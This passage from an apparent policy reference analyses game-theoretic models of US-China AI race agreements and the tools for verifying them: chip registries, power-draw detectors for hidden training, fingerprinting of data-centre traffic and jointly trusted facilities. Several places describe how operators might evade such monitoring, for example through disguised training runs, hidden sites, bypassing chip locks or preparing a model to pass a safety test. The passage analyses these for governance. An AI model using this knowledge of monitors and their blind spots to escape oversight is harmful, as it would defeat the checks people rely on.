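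Downs and colleagues expect agreements that demand little to have little enforcement, and they find this pattern in most of the arms agreements they examine. SALT II, an agreement on strategic weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Where agreements became more demanding, as in trade, enforcement grew too. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade from 1948, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995, authorises retaliation unless every member objects.

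The change from GATT to the WTO is also a counterexample to lock-in, since a weak system lasted for almost 50 years and then became much stronger without a great disaster beforehand. The United States imposed or publicly threatened its own retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT between 1974 and 1994. This made the old system uncomfortable for other countries, and some scholars credit the pressure with the reform. But the stronger system depended on continued American support. By the end of 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments to the WTO's appeals body that it could no longer hear cases, so a losing country could keep a ruling from becoming final by appealing. A strong body can therefore become weak again, even with a large staff and nearly universal membership.

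Changing what inspectors check can work better than spending more on the old approach. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but Downs and colleagues report that discharges were between three and 30 times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which prevent much of the pollution and are easy to see in port. Officials could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits the visibility of the tanks, while Downs and colleagues emphasise the threat of detention. Both were probably necessary, since the expected penalty depends on the chance of detection as well as the penalty's size.

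### Replies to the argument

Members of the managerial school reasonably reply that retaliation can hurt countries that have kept the rules, begin a cycle of counter-retaliation and damage cooperation on other matters. Strong sanctions also usually come from powerful states and fall on weak ones, which makes them look illegitimate. Detection alone can deter some violations, because a secret advantage may disappear once others know about it. For example, if rivals that discovered a secret AI training run could quickly resume their own training, the violator would gain little, even without a formal penalty.

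Some deep agreements have also had little enforcement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and the first START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist, but suggest that changes in the Soviet Union had already removed much of the reason for keeping the weapons. They may be right, but this makes their theory hard to disprove, since one could explain any deep agreement without enforcement in the same way.

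In "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?", Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They reply that governments know much less about how to produce such changes than about how to enforce rules. They also admit that strongly enforced agreements are too rare to compare the depth of many agreements with the strength of their enforcement, as they would ideally do. Their argument is therefore better at showing that high compliance proves little than at showing how much enforcement a particular agreement needs.

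Downs and colleagues also suggest why leaders keep penalties low. A trade minister may want other countries to keep their promises but also want to be able to break her own when an important industry demands protection. Leaders in this position choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to accept when breaking the rules is politically valuable.

### Treaties that politicians design to be weak

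Elections give politicians another reason to prefer a weak treaty. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models a government that negotiates an environmental agreement with a foreign country and then faces an election. The winner decides whether to comply or accept a sanction. Compliance is less burdensome for a "green" party than for the typical voter, and more burdensome for a "brown" party.

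Suppose compliance costs the green party 2, the typical voter 3 and the brown party 4. A party complies only if the sanction is larger than its own cost.

| Sanction | Green party | Brown party | Voter's gain from electing the better party | Type of treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violates | Violates | None | Ineffective |
| 2.1 | Complies | Violates | 0.9 from electing brown | Weak |
| 3.9 | Complies | Violates | 0.9 from electing green | Weak |
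| 5 | Complies | Complies | None | Strong |

If the sanction for not complying is 5, both parties would comply, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer either. A green government can win votes by choosing a sanction of 3.9, because only the green party would then comply, and the voter prefers the compliance cost of 3 to the sanction. A brown government can choose 2.1, because the voter would then rather accept the sanction than comply, and only the brown party would accept it. Both kinds of government prefer a weak treaty if they value staying in office highly enough.

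If compliance were worth 6 to the foreign country and cost the voter 3, a strong treaty would produce a total gain of 3. A weak treaty would lose that gain whenever the brown party won. If compliance were worth only 2.5, having no treaty would be best, but politicians might still sign a weak one for its electoral benefits. In the model, weak treaties are less likely when sanctions waste more resources or when elections depend mostly on other issues.

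Technology can serve the same purpose as sanctions because it makes compliance cheaper. A government that wants a weak treaty may invest just enough for the green party to comply but not enough for the brown party. If violations then become more damaging to a violator's reputation, the government can cut its investment by the same amount, leaving compliance no more likely than before. Spending on technology therefore does not prove that a government wants a strong agreement.

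In this model, governments end up with a weak treaty because they want one, whereas in lock-in they fail to coordinate on a strong one. Adding founding members would not help, but agreement between the main domestic parties would, because politicians would then have less to gain from a treaty that only one side would honour.

The theory seems most relevant to countries where parties disagree sharply about an agreement and voters care about it. Battaglini and Harstad mention the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States never ratified and Canada ratified but later abandoned. They also test the model on environmental treaties from the previous 40 years, though they call the evidence preliminary. The theory does not directly explain the behaviour of China or the Soviet Union, which had no competitive elections. In the BWC talks, both democracies and authoritarian states have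 objected, so electoral incentives can explain only part of the deadlock.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Proposals for AI already draw on lessons from past cooperation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) does so for the two leading AI powers. Four treaties are too few to estimate how often bodies that start weak stay weak. People also remember these four because something notable happened to them. Bodies that diplomats discussed but never created leave much less of a record, so a list of famous treaties makes forming such a body look easier than it is.

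The possible causes of success are also hard to separate. When the IAEA gained new powers in the 1990s, inspectors had just exposed Iraq's programme, the Cold War had ended, and the United States was unusually powerful and wanted stricter controls. The Montreal Protocol gained its fund while the science was becoming clearer and substitutes were becoming available. Nobody can test whether either would have succeeded with the shock but without great-power support, or with a larger founding budget and no shock.

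The IAEA and GATT both started weak and grew stronger, which rules out the simplest version of lock-in, where a body that starts weak always stays weak. In a more careful version, a weak body stays weak until something pushes support over a threshold. This version fits both their growth and the BWC's long stagnation. But because it can explain either outcome, these cases don't test it severely unless someone can identify the threshold in advance.

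One partial test is whether support lasts after the event that raised it. States went on accepting the IAEA's Additional Protocol for decades after the Iraqi discovery, as one would expect if it had permanently changed what governments thought inspectors should do. By contrast, the United States later disabled much of what it had helped build at the WTO. Nearly three decades of steady funding for the CTBT have improved detection but have not brought the treaty into force.

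The successful cases also took time that an AI agreement may not have. The IAEA had been inspecting for about three decades before the discovery in Iraq, and its board took another six years to approve the Additional Protocol.

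## When rival AI developers can sustain an agreement

A government that keeps an AI agreement may have only months to respond to a rival's secret advance. Whether the agreement survives depends partly on how much each side could gain by cheating, and researchers who model the race between the United States and China disagree about this.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a lack of trust

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND model a race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Their report's title refers to a prisoner's dilemma, but the model can also produce a coordination game. Each country chooses either a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of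 being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, war or losing control of the AI.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, so the head start is worth 2.4. If *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, each does better by accelerating only if the other accelerates too, which makes it a coordination game.

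Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both cases, because a country whose rival has accelerated bears *c* whether or not it holds back. This assumes that two reckless programmes are no more dangerous than one. If the second programme added another 3 to *c*, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the extensions they have not modelled.

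Repeated play can sustain cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but the arrival of AGI would end the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each round, and an income that countries earn until it does. Suppose *c* is 1 and a country at the normal pace earns 0.5 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. Restraint is then stable only if the chance of AGI arriving is below about 26 per cent per round. If that chance rose over time, an agreement could hold for years and then fail as AGI came close.

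Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a trust dilemma, or coordination game. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption but argue that it also makes racing extremely dangerous. A rival might attack the leader's data centres before the leader gained that advantage. A system able to defeat armies would be disastrous if its developers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

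Katzke and Futerman think that the danger (RAND's *c*) grows with the prize (RAND's *A*), so anyone who believes in a huge prize must also believe in a huge danger. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to show restraint if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. In the coordination game at the start of this reference, that threshold was 50 per cent. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would probably not need formal enforcement.

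But the payoff of 0 for restraining alone seems too high, which favours their argument. They assume that states care most about survival and see being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome, yet a state that restrains alone ends up only 1 point worse off than in a race. If that outcome were worth −50, a state would need to be more than 86 per cent sure that its rival would also restrain itself. A trust dilemma can therefore require very good verification. The payoff of 2 for racing alone may also be too low, because a government that wanted dominance for its own sake might value it above the 10 for mutual restraint, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

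*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's best choice is to sabotage the other. Repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time. As in the other two models, fear of catastrophe is what makes restraint attractive.

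### When the leader would sign

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, combine the disputed beliefs in one formula. Their subject is a proposed device inside AI chips that could prove how the chips had been used or block forbidden uses. They set the value of an equal agreement at 1, and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If winning the race is worth *v*, the race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and the first to cheat otherwise wins with probability *s*, then cheating does not pay as long as

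*v*(1 − *d*)*s* < 1

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the first row reasonable and think that quick detection would keep a cheater's chance of winning below 74 per cent. They base the 10 per cent on a 2023 survey, in which the median machine learning researcher saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and on the assumption that an uncontrolled race would be riskier. Their figure for the value of winning has no such support. They acknowledge that it might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity.

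They also state that an agreement is stable whatever a cheater's chance of winning if *d* is greater than 1/*v*, but their own formula requires *d* to be greater than 1 − 1/*v*. The difference matters most for governments that value winning highly. If winning is worth 5, the chance of catastrophe must be above 80 per cent to rule out any gain from cheating, whereas the stated condition puts the threshold at 20 per cent.

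The same formula shows why the leader in a race may refuse to join an agreement. With the values in the first row, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing and 1 from an equal agreement. It would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent. Its rival, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, expects 0.27 from racing, so it could concede a lot and still prefer an agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could make concessions until the leader preferred to join.

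Better technology does not always make such an agreement more stable. Chips that blocked forbidden uses would prevent ordinary cheating, but a state that secretly found a way around the block could race while its rivals' chips still restricted them. Aarne and Petrie think this might give the cheater a larger advantage than it would have under an agreement that only verified compliance.

The prisoner's dilemma fits better if governments think winning is worth far more than sharing, catastrophe is unlikely, and a head start will probably decide the race, while the trust dilemma fits better if they think the opposite. Neither side of the dispute has measured what the American and Chinese governments believe about these things.

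### Competition between firms

Firms in one country also race, but for profit. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves. Whenever the better of the two AIs is too advanced for current safety methods, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

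When two firms start level and safe, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium if the risk is low, because either firm would do better by racing. If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria. A leading firm then can't bring about the better outcome just by slowing down, because the outcome also depends on whether its rival will stop after catching up. Faster safety research favours pacing by lowering the levels of risk that separate the three cases. These levels would fall by four-fifths if safety advanced at nine-tenths of the firms' top speed instead of half.

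Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that if a firm sees its rival's new models only after a delay, racing is an equilibrium at every level of risk. For some intermediate risks, pacing is also an equilibrium, but only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. If the risk is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay.

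Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to rivalry between the United States and China, though there are two important differences. The firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, and would find pacing easier if they also cared about harm to everyone else. A government could also make real firms accept and pay for inspections, but nobody could compel the two states to do so.

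A government that restrains its own firms may make the world less safe if a foreign rival keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind. One domestic rule slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. If we ignore the follower, this rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. With the follower racing, it raises the global probability from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader most at the dangerous late stage, when the follower can catch up. A different domestic rule, which limits capability research to 5 per cent of the leader's computing power throughout and gives safety research 25 per cent, lowers the global probability to 41 per cent.

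These probabilities describe an alarming scenario that Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are not estimates, but they illustrate why an agreement among American firms could not simply replace one between governments.

### Four payoffs and a chance of being caught

Gan then assumes the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma and asks when monitoring could still sustain an agreement. The agreement would pause capability research for 36 months while safety research continues. Each government values survival at 1 and full control of the resulting technology at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side advances while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Active development reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

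| Outcome for one government | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (*C*) | 90% of (1 + 2), minus 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and its rival never responds (*T*) | 80% of (1 + 4), minus 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (*R*) | 60% of (1 + 2), minus 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances (*S*) | 80% of 1, minus 0.2 | 0.6 |

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, each pays *km* in advance, where *k* is the cost of a unit of monitoring, and then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. When one side cheats, proof reaches the other at a random time, at an average rate of *m* findings a month.

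The victim has a limited response window, *w*, before it loses its position. If proof of cheating arrives within the window, the victim can restart its own programme, and the cheater gets the payoff of an ordinary race, *R*, instead of *T*. The rival's return to the race is the only penalty, and a monitoring body would do no more than trigger it. The threat to restart is credible with these payoffs because a victim that discovers cheating in time gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting.

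Monitoring has to meet two conditions. It must deter cheating, and it must be cheap enough for both governments to accept.

The chance that no proof arrives within the window is *e*^(−*mw*), which falls as monitoring increases or the window lengthens. A cheater gets *T* with that probability and *R* otherwise. Complying is at least as good if

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w*

The logarithm is 0.383 in Gan's example, and the window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so *m* must be at least 0.0319. Monitoring this light would take 31 months on average to produce a finding and would catch a cheater in time in only 32 per cent of cases. It still deters cheating because a cheater who is caught loses 1.5 compared with complying, while one who escapes gains only 0.7.

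A government will accept the agreement only if monitoring costs no more than it gains from cooperating:

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*k*

When *k* is 27, the limit is 1.5/27, or 0.0556. So an agreement is possible at the start if monitoring is between 0.0319 and 0.0556.

Even the most monitoring the governments would accept would miss about half of all breakouts. Catching 90 per cent of them within the window would require an *m* of about 0.19 and cost a government 5.2, more than three times its whole gain from cooperating. The agreement therefore has to work mainly through deterrence, which makes it sensitive to how much the rival values a successful breakout. If that value were 4.2 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require an *m* of 0.063, more than either government would accept.

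### Why the agreement runs out of time

The response window shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply. In Gan's scenario, each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme launched later makes faster progress. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, twice its six-month lag, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution disappears as the gap closes. After two years of full compliance, the capability gap is unchanged, but the follower could close it in less than six months.

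| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Cost to each government | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so both governments still gain slightly from the agreement at month 18 but would lose from it at month 24. They could support cooperation until month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but neither government would be willing to pay for it.

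Cooperation stops being supportable sooner if the victim responds slowly. It would be supportable only until month 14.8 if the victim needed one month to restart its programme, and only until month 10.9 if it needed two. The limit would also fall to month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of six.

### The cost below which an agreement can begin

Halving the cost of monitoring, to a *k* of 13.5, keeps cooperation supportable until month 31.8, when the game stops applying. By then, less of the 36-month pause remains than a follower would need to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. Doubling *k* to 54 rules out cooperation from the beginning, because the governments would accept an *m* of at most 0.0278 and deterrence requires 0.0319.

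The dividing line is a *k* of about 47, where the monitoring needed at the start uses up the entire gain from cooperating. This suggests that the effect of early spending on cheaper monitoring would have a threshold, but this is an inference because Gan does not model governments' investment decisions. The rows for 45 and 36 below interpolate between Gan's dates.

| Cost of monitoring (*k*) | Gain to each government at the start | Last month of cooperation |
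|---|---|---|
| 54 | No agreement | – |
| 48 | No agreement | – |
| 45 | 0.06 | About 2 |
| 36 | 0.35 | About 10 |
| 27 | 0.64 | 18.9 |
| 13.5 | 1.07 | 31.8 or later |

Spending that lowered *k* from 54 to 48 would not make an agreement possible. Spending more to lower it to 45 would, but the agreement would last only about two months. Most of the benefit comes from getting *k* well below the threshold, so a programme that stopped as soon as an agreement became possible would achieve very little.

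This threshold can create two lasting outcomes. Suppose *k* starts at 54, and each government can lower it by 9 at a cost of 0.1. If only one invests, *k* falls to 45 and each government gains 0.06 from the agreement, so the investor loses 0.04 overall. If both invest, *k* falls to 36 and each gains 0.35, or 0.25 after the cost. A government should therefore invest if it expects the other to, and not otherwise. Both investing and neither investing are equilibria, though both governments would prefer the first.

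One determined government might escape this trap by making both improvements itself. If it could do so for 0.2, it would still have a net gain of 0.15. The trap is more likely where each side has to do part of the work, for example by making its own data centres easier to inspect.

Nobody can yet say whether the real cost, *k*, is above or below the threshold. Gan measures *k* in the same abstract units as the payoffs, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Changing any of those values would change the threshold of 47. If a successful breakout were worth 4.2, *k* would have to be below about 24, and Gan's baseline of 27 would be too high.

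### Why racing remains an equilibrium

Affordable monitoring makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose both governments have accepted the agreement and paid for the minimum monitoring, but one expects the other to race anyway. If the government with this expectation pauses, it has a 32 per cent chance of finding out in time and getting a payoff of 1.0. Otherwise it gets 0.6, so its average payoff is 0.73. If it races, it gets 1.0. Mutual racing is therefore still an equilibrium under the agreement, and Gan proves that this is true for any finite amount of monitoring.

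Monitoring has in effect turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. How much the governments have to trust each other now depends on how much monitoring they have. The figures below follow from Gan's payoffs at the start of the pause, with *k* = 27.

| Monitoring (*m*) | Confidence needed that the rival will pause | Gain left after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0319 | 100% | 0.64 |
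| 0.0450 | 52% | 0.29 |
| 0.0556 | 36% | 0 |

Both governments prefer the lowest level of monitoring that could support cooperation, because it costs least. At that level, cheating and complying are equally good even when the rival is certain to comply, so the slightest doubt makes racing the better choice. More monitoring would keep compliance the better choice despite some doubt, but it uses up the gain that made the agreement attractive. If *k* were 13.5, the governments could pay for a monitoring level *m* of 0.0556 and still keep half of their gain. Cheaper monitoring would therefore make an agreement easier to trust as well as longer, though the parties would still need some way to reach the better equilibrium.

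### When more danger makes an agreement harder

In the models of Katzke and Futerman and of Aarne and Petrie, a greater risk of catastrophe makes restraint more stable. Gan finds that it can also undermine deterrence. The worked example uses a 40 per cent risk, but in the underlying scenario a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, a government that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it.

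In this scenario, safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart it becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, however, the response window is too short for the governments to pay for deterrence, so they can sustain an agreement only between those two dates. If a race carries a 28 per cent risk instead, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so much less that the governments can sustain the agreement for only a few days at the baseline cost.

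This is a problem for agreements that rely on the victim's own retaliation. An enforcement body that could punish a cheater another way, such as by cutting off its chip supply, would not need anyone to restart a race that everybody feared. Gan does not model such a body, and the two most powerful states might not submit to one.

### Closer rivals and better terms

An agreement is harder to sustain when rivals are closer in research capacity. A follower that matches the leader's capacity but is still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could begin at the baseline cost, but one could at half that cost, because the required window would be only 3.45 months.

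If the two countries were equally advanced, any secret progress would immediately put the cheater ahead. Monitoring could then help only if a small lead were not decisive. If a decisive lead required the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, the countries could sustain cooperation until month 12.4. If it required only six months, cooperation could never begin.

The last date also depends on the share of control the leader expects. If the leader expects 55 per cent instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out, so the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader expects 45 per cent, the date moves to month 25.7. The concessions that Aarne and Petrie suggest for bringing in a reluctant leader could therefore make the follower harder to deter later.

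An agreement can last longer if the follower also makes a verified commitment to match the leader's safety research. In Gan's simulation, this commitment cuts the risk under a compliant 36-month pause by about a third. In the worked example, that lowers the risk from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Each side then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring. Cooperation can then be sustained until month 25.5, provided that checking the safety research does not add too much to the cost.

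### What the dates leave out

Gan's dates depend heavily on what counts as a successful breakout. The model counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the point at which the leader stopped. But in the same simulation, a leader that restarted after the full pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. If only that achievement mattered, the follower's breakout would fail, and the window based on catching up would be the wrong measure. The model fits a world in which even a temporary lead is dangerous, for example because a country could use it to attack.

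Gan also assumes that the leader would always need 12 months of cheating to achieve a decisive breakout, even though its computing power grows too. If that time shrank as its computing power grew, the last date would be month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

The game covers only one round of decisions at a time. Governments that expected to renew the agreement repeatedly might cooperate more readily, because they would have more to lose. On the other hand, every finding in the model is true and public, whereas real inspectors could raise false alarms. A false alarm that restarted the race would deprive both sides of the benefits of an agreement that neither had broken.

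The monitoring cost *k* is probably too low as well, because it counts only resources, not the risk that inspectors will expose secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, consider this risk the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to monitor than most military technology, because building it would require enormous data centres that states could keep separate from their military systems. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to train such systems at smaller or more scattered sites. The effective cost of monitoring could stay above the threshold for a government that feared exposure, even if the equipment and inspectors were almost free.

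## What must be built before an AI agreement can be checked

Gan's model has a single number for the cost of monitoring, but real inspectors would need several tools. They would have to find out where the world's AI chips are, what the large data centres are using them for, and whether the work an operator declares matches what its chips do. Self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

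A ban on "dangerous AI development" is too vague to enforce by inspection, so governments would first have to turn it into claims that somebody can check. Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, treat this as a separate problem. Amodo, a hardware company that builds verification tools, gives examples in its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. One claim might be that certain chips only run finished models and never train new ones. Another might be that a training run uses the agreed code and data. Amodo wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim.

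### Finding the chips

Chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because they are physical objects. Very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and follow it to a registered data centre.

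Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But a chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

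Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the declared chips and install cameras to check that none left the building. Later chips might prove their approximate location by how quickly they respond to servers in known places, but this would probably require better security than chips have now.

If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Each chip sold before tracking starts makes that search harder. A chip registry is therefore more useful the earlier somebody sets it up, even if no agreement is expected soon.

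### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are computing. Their electricity use gives one clue. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one chip and built a detector from recordings of permitted work only. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second intervals that contained prohibited training, including training Kimpson had disguised. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

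These results come from one chip, hosted by Amodo, running a model far smaller than frontier models. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, and the method needs complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. False alarms could also become a problem. The test produced only one, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at the same rate per chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour.

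Inspectors could also monitor the cables between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every such connection and compute a short fingerprint of the data passing through. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, which do not reveal the data, while the operator would have to keep the original data. The device would not stop secret work inside the building, but it should make it very hard to send the results out unrecorded. It depends on physical monitoring to confirm that no other connection exists.

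The fingerprints would allow inspectors to check declared work later, in four steps.

1. The operator declares what it ran, and the inspectors choose some of the records at random.
2. The operator sends the original data for those records to a secure data centre that both sides trust.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, run the computation again and test whether it followed the rules.
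4. The inspectors learn the result but never see the data.

Checking a small random sample of an operator's records can be enough to detect misreporting. If a fraction *p* of the records is misreported, the chance that *k* random checks will find at least one misreported record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting of 0.1 per cent with 96 per cent confidence, however many records there are. If a one-in-three chance of detection were enough to deter cheating, as it nearly is in Gan's example, about 400 checks would do. But the same number of misreported records is a smaller fraction of a larger operator's total. If the operator had ten times as many records, finding the violation with 96 per cent confidence would take about 32,000 checks.

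The jointly trusted data centre is the hardest part to build, because each side would need to be sure the other had not tampered with it. The inspectors may also have secrets to protect. Harack's example is a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, which might itself contain such knowledge. An operator that saw the test in advance could also prepare a model to pass it without making the model safer.

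Some tools would make a violation impractical instead of detecting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger amount of data that groups would have to exchange to train a model together.

### What is ready and what is not

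| Tool | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Usable at once, given access |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure computing on existing chips | Demonstrated for commercial secrets, doubtful for state secrets |
| Power measurement | Laboratory result on one chip |
| Network fingerprints and re-running | Published design, with a one-rack pilot under way |
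| Secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then installation |
| Jointly trusted data centre | A few years of serious work |

The secure computing in the table lets an outsider confirm which code ran on private data without seeing the data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this in an exchange where each side kept its data private. Harack thinks their approach could work at scale today, but he wouldn't rely on current chips to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current versions of the technology also did not yet cover jobs that run on several chips at once, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

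The secure processor is a version of the device that Aarne and Petrie discuss. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also list projects that must start early, including the jointly trusted data centre, chip tracking and better protection against model theft.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that rules on AI development and use in data centres could not be verified at the time of writing. It concluded that verification appeared possible within a few years if serious efforts were made, and its summary of what is feasible assumes five years of such effort. Verification would require special-purpose hardware in data centres and a jointly trusted facility.

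Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make an agreement harder to check. They assumed that developers could spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms would rapidly reduce the number of chips needed, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. Their conclusion is therefore more reassuring than if they had assumed a few large civilian data centres. But it is a forecast by researchers in the field, and nobody has tested it by building the whole system.

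In April 2026 Harack still expected a more complete system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Those years begin only when the work does, so a government that funds it only after an agreement is reached should expect to wait several more years before it can check compliance without intrusive inspections.

### The enforcement breaking point

Inspectors may also have more sites to watch by the time the tools are ready. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so an agreement has to cover ever smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the amount of computing power below which a given policy stops working.

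Koopmanschap and Barten apply this idea to three tasks: controlling what monitored data centres do, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites can reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but the smaller a site is below that, the harder it is to tell from an ordinary building. The 10-megawatt estimate rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not completely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

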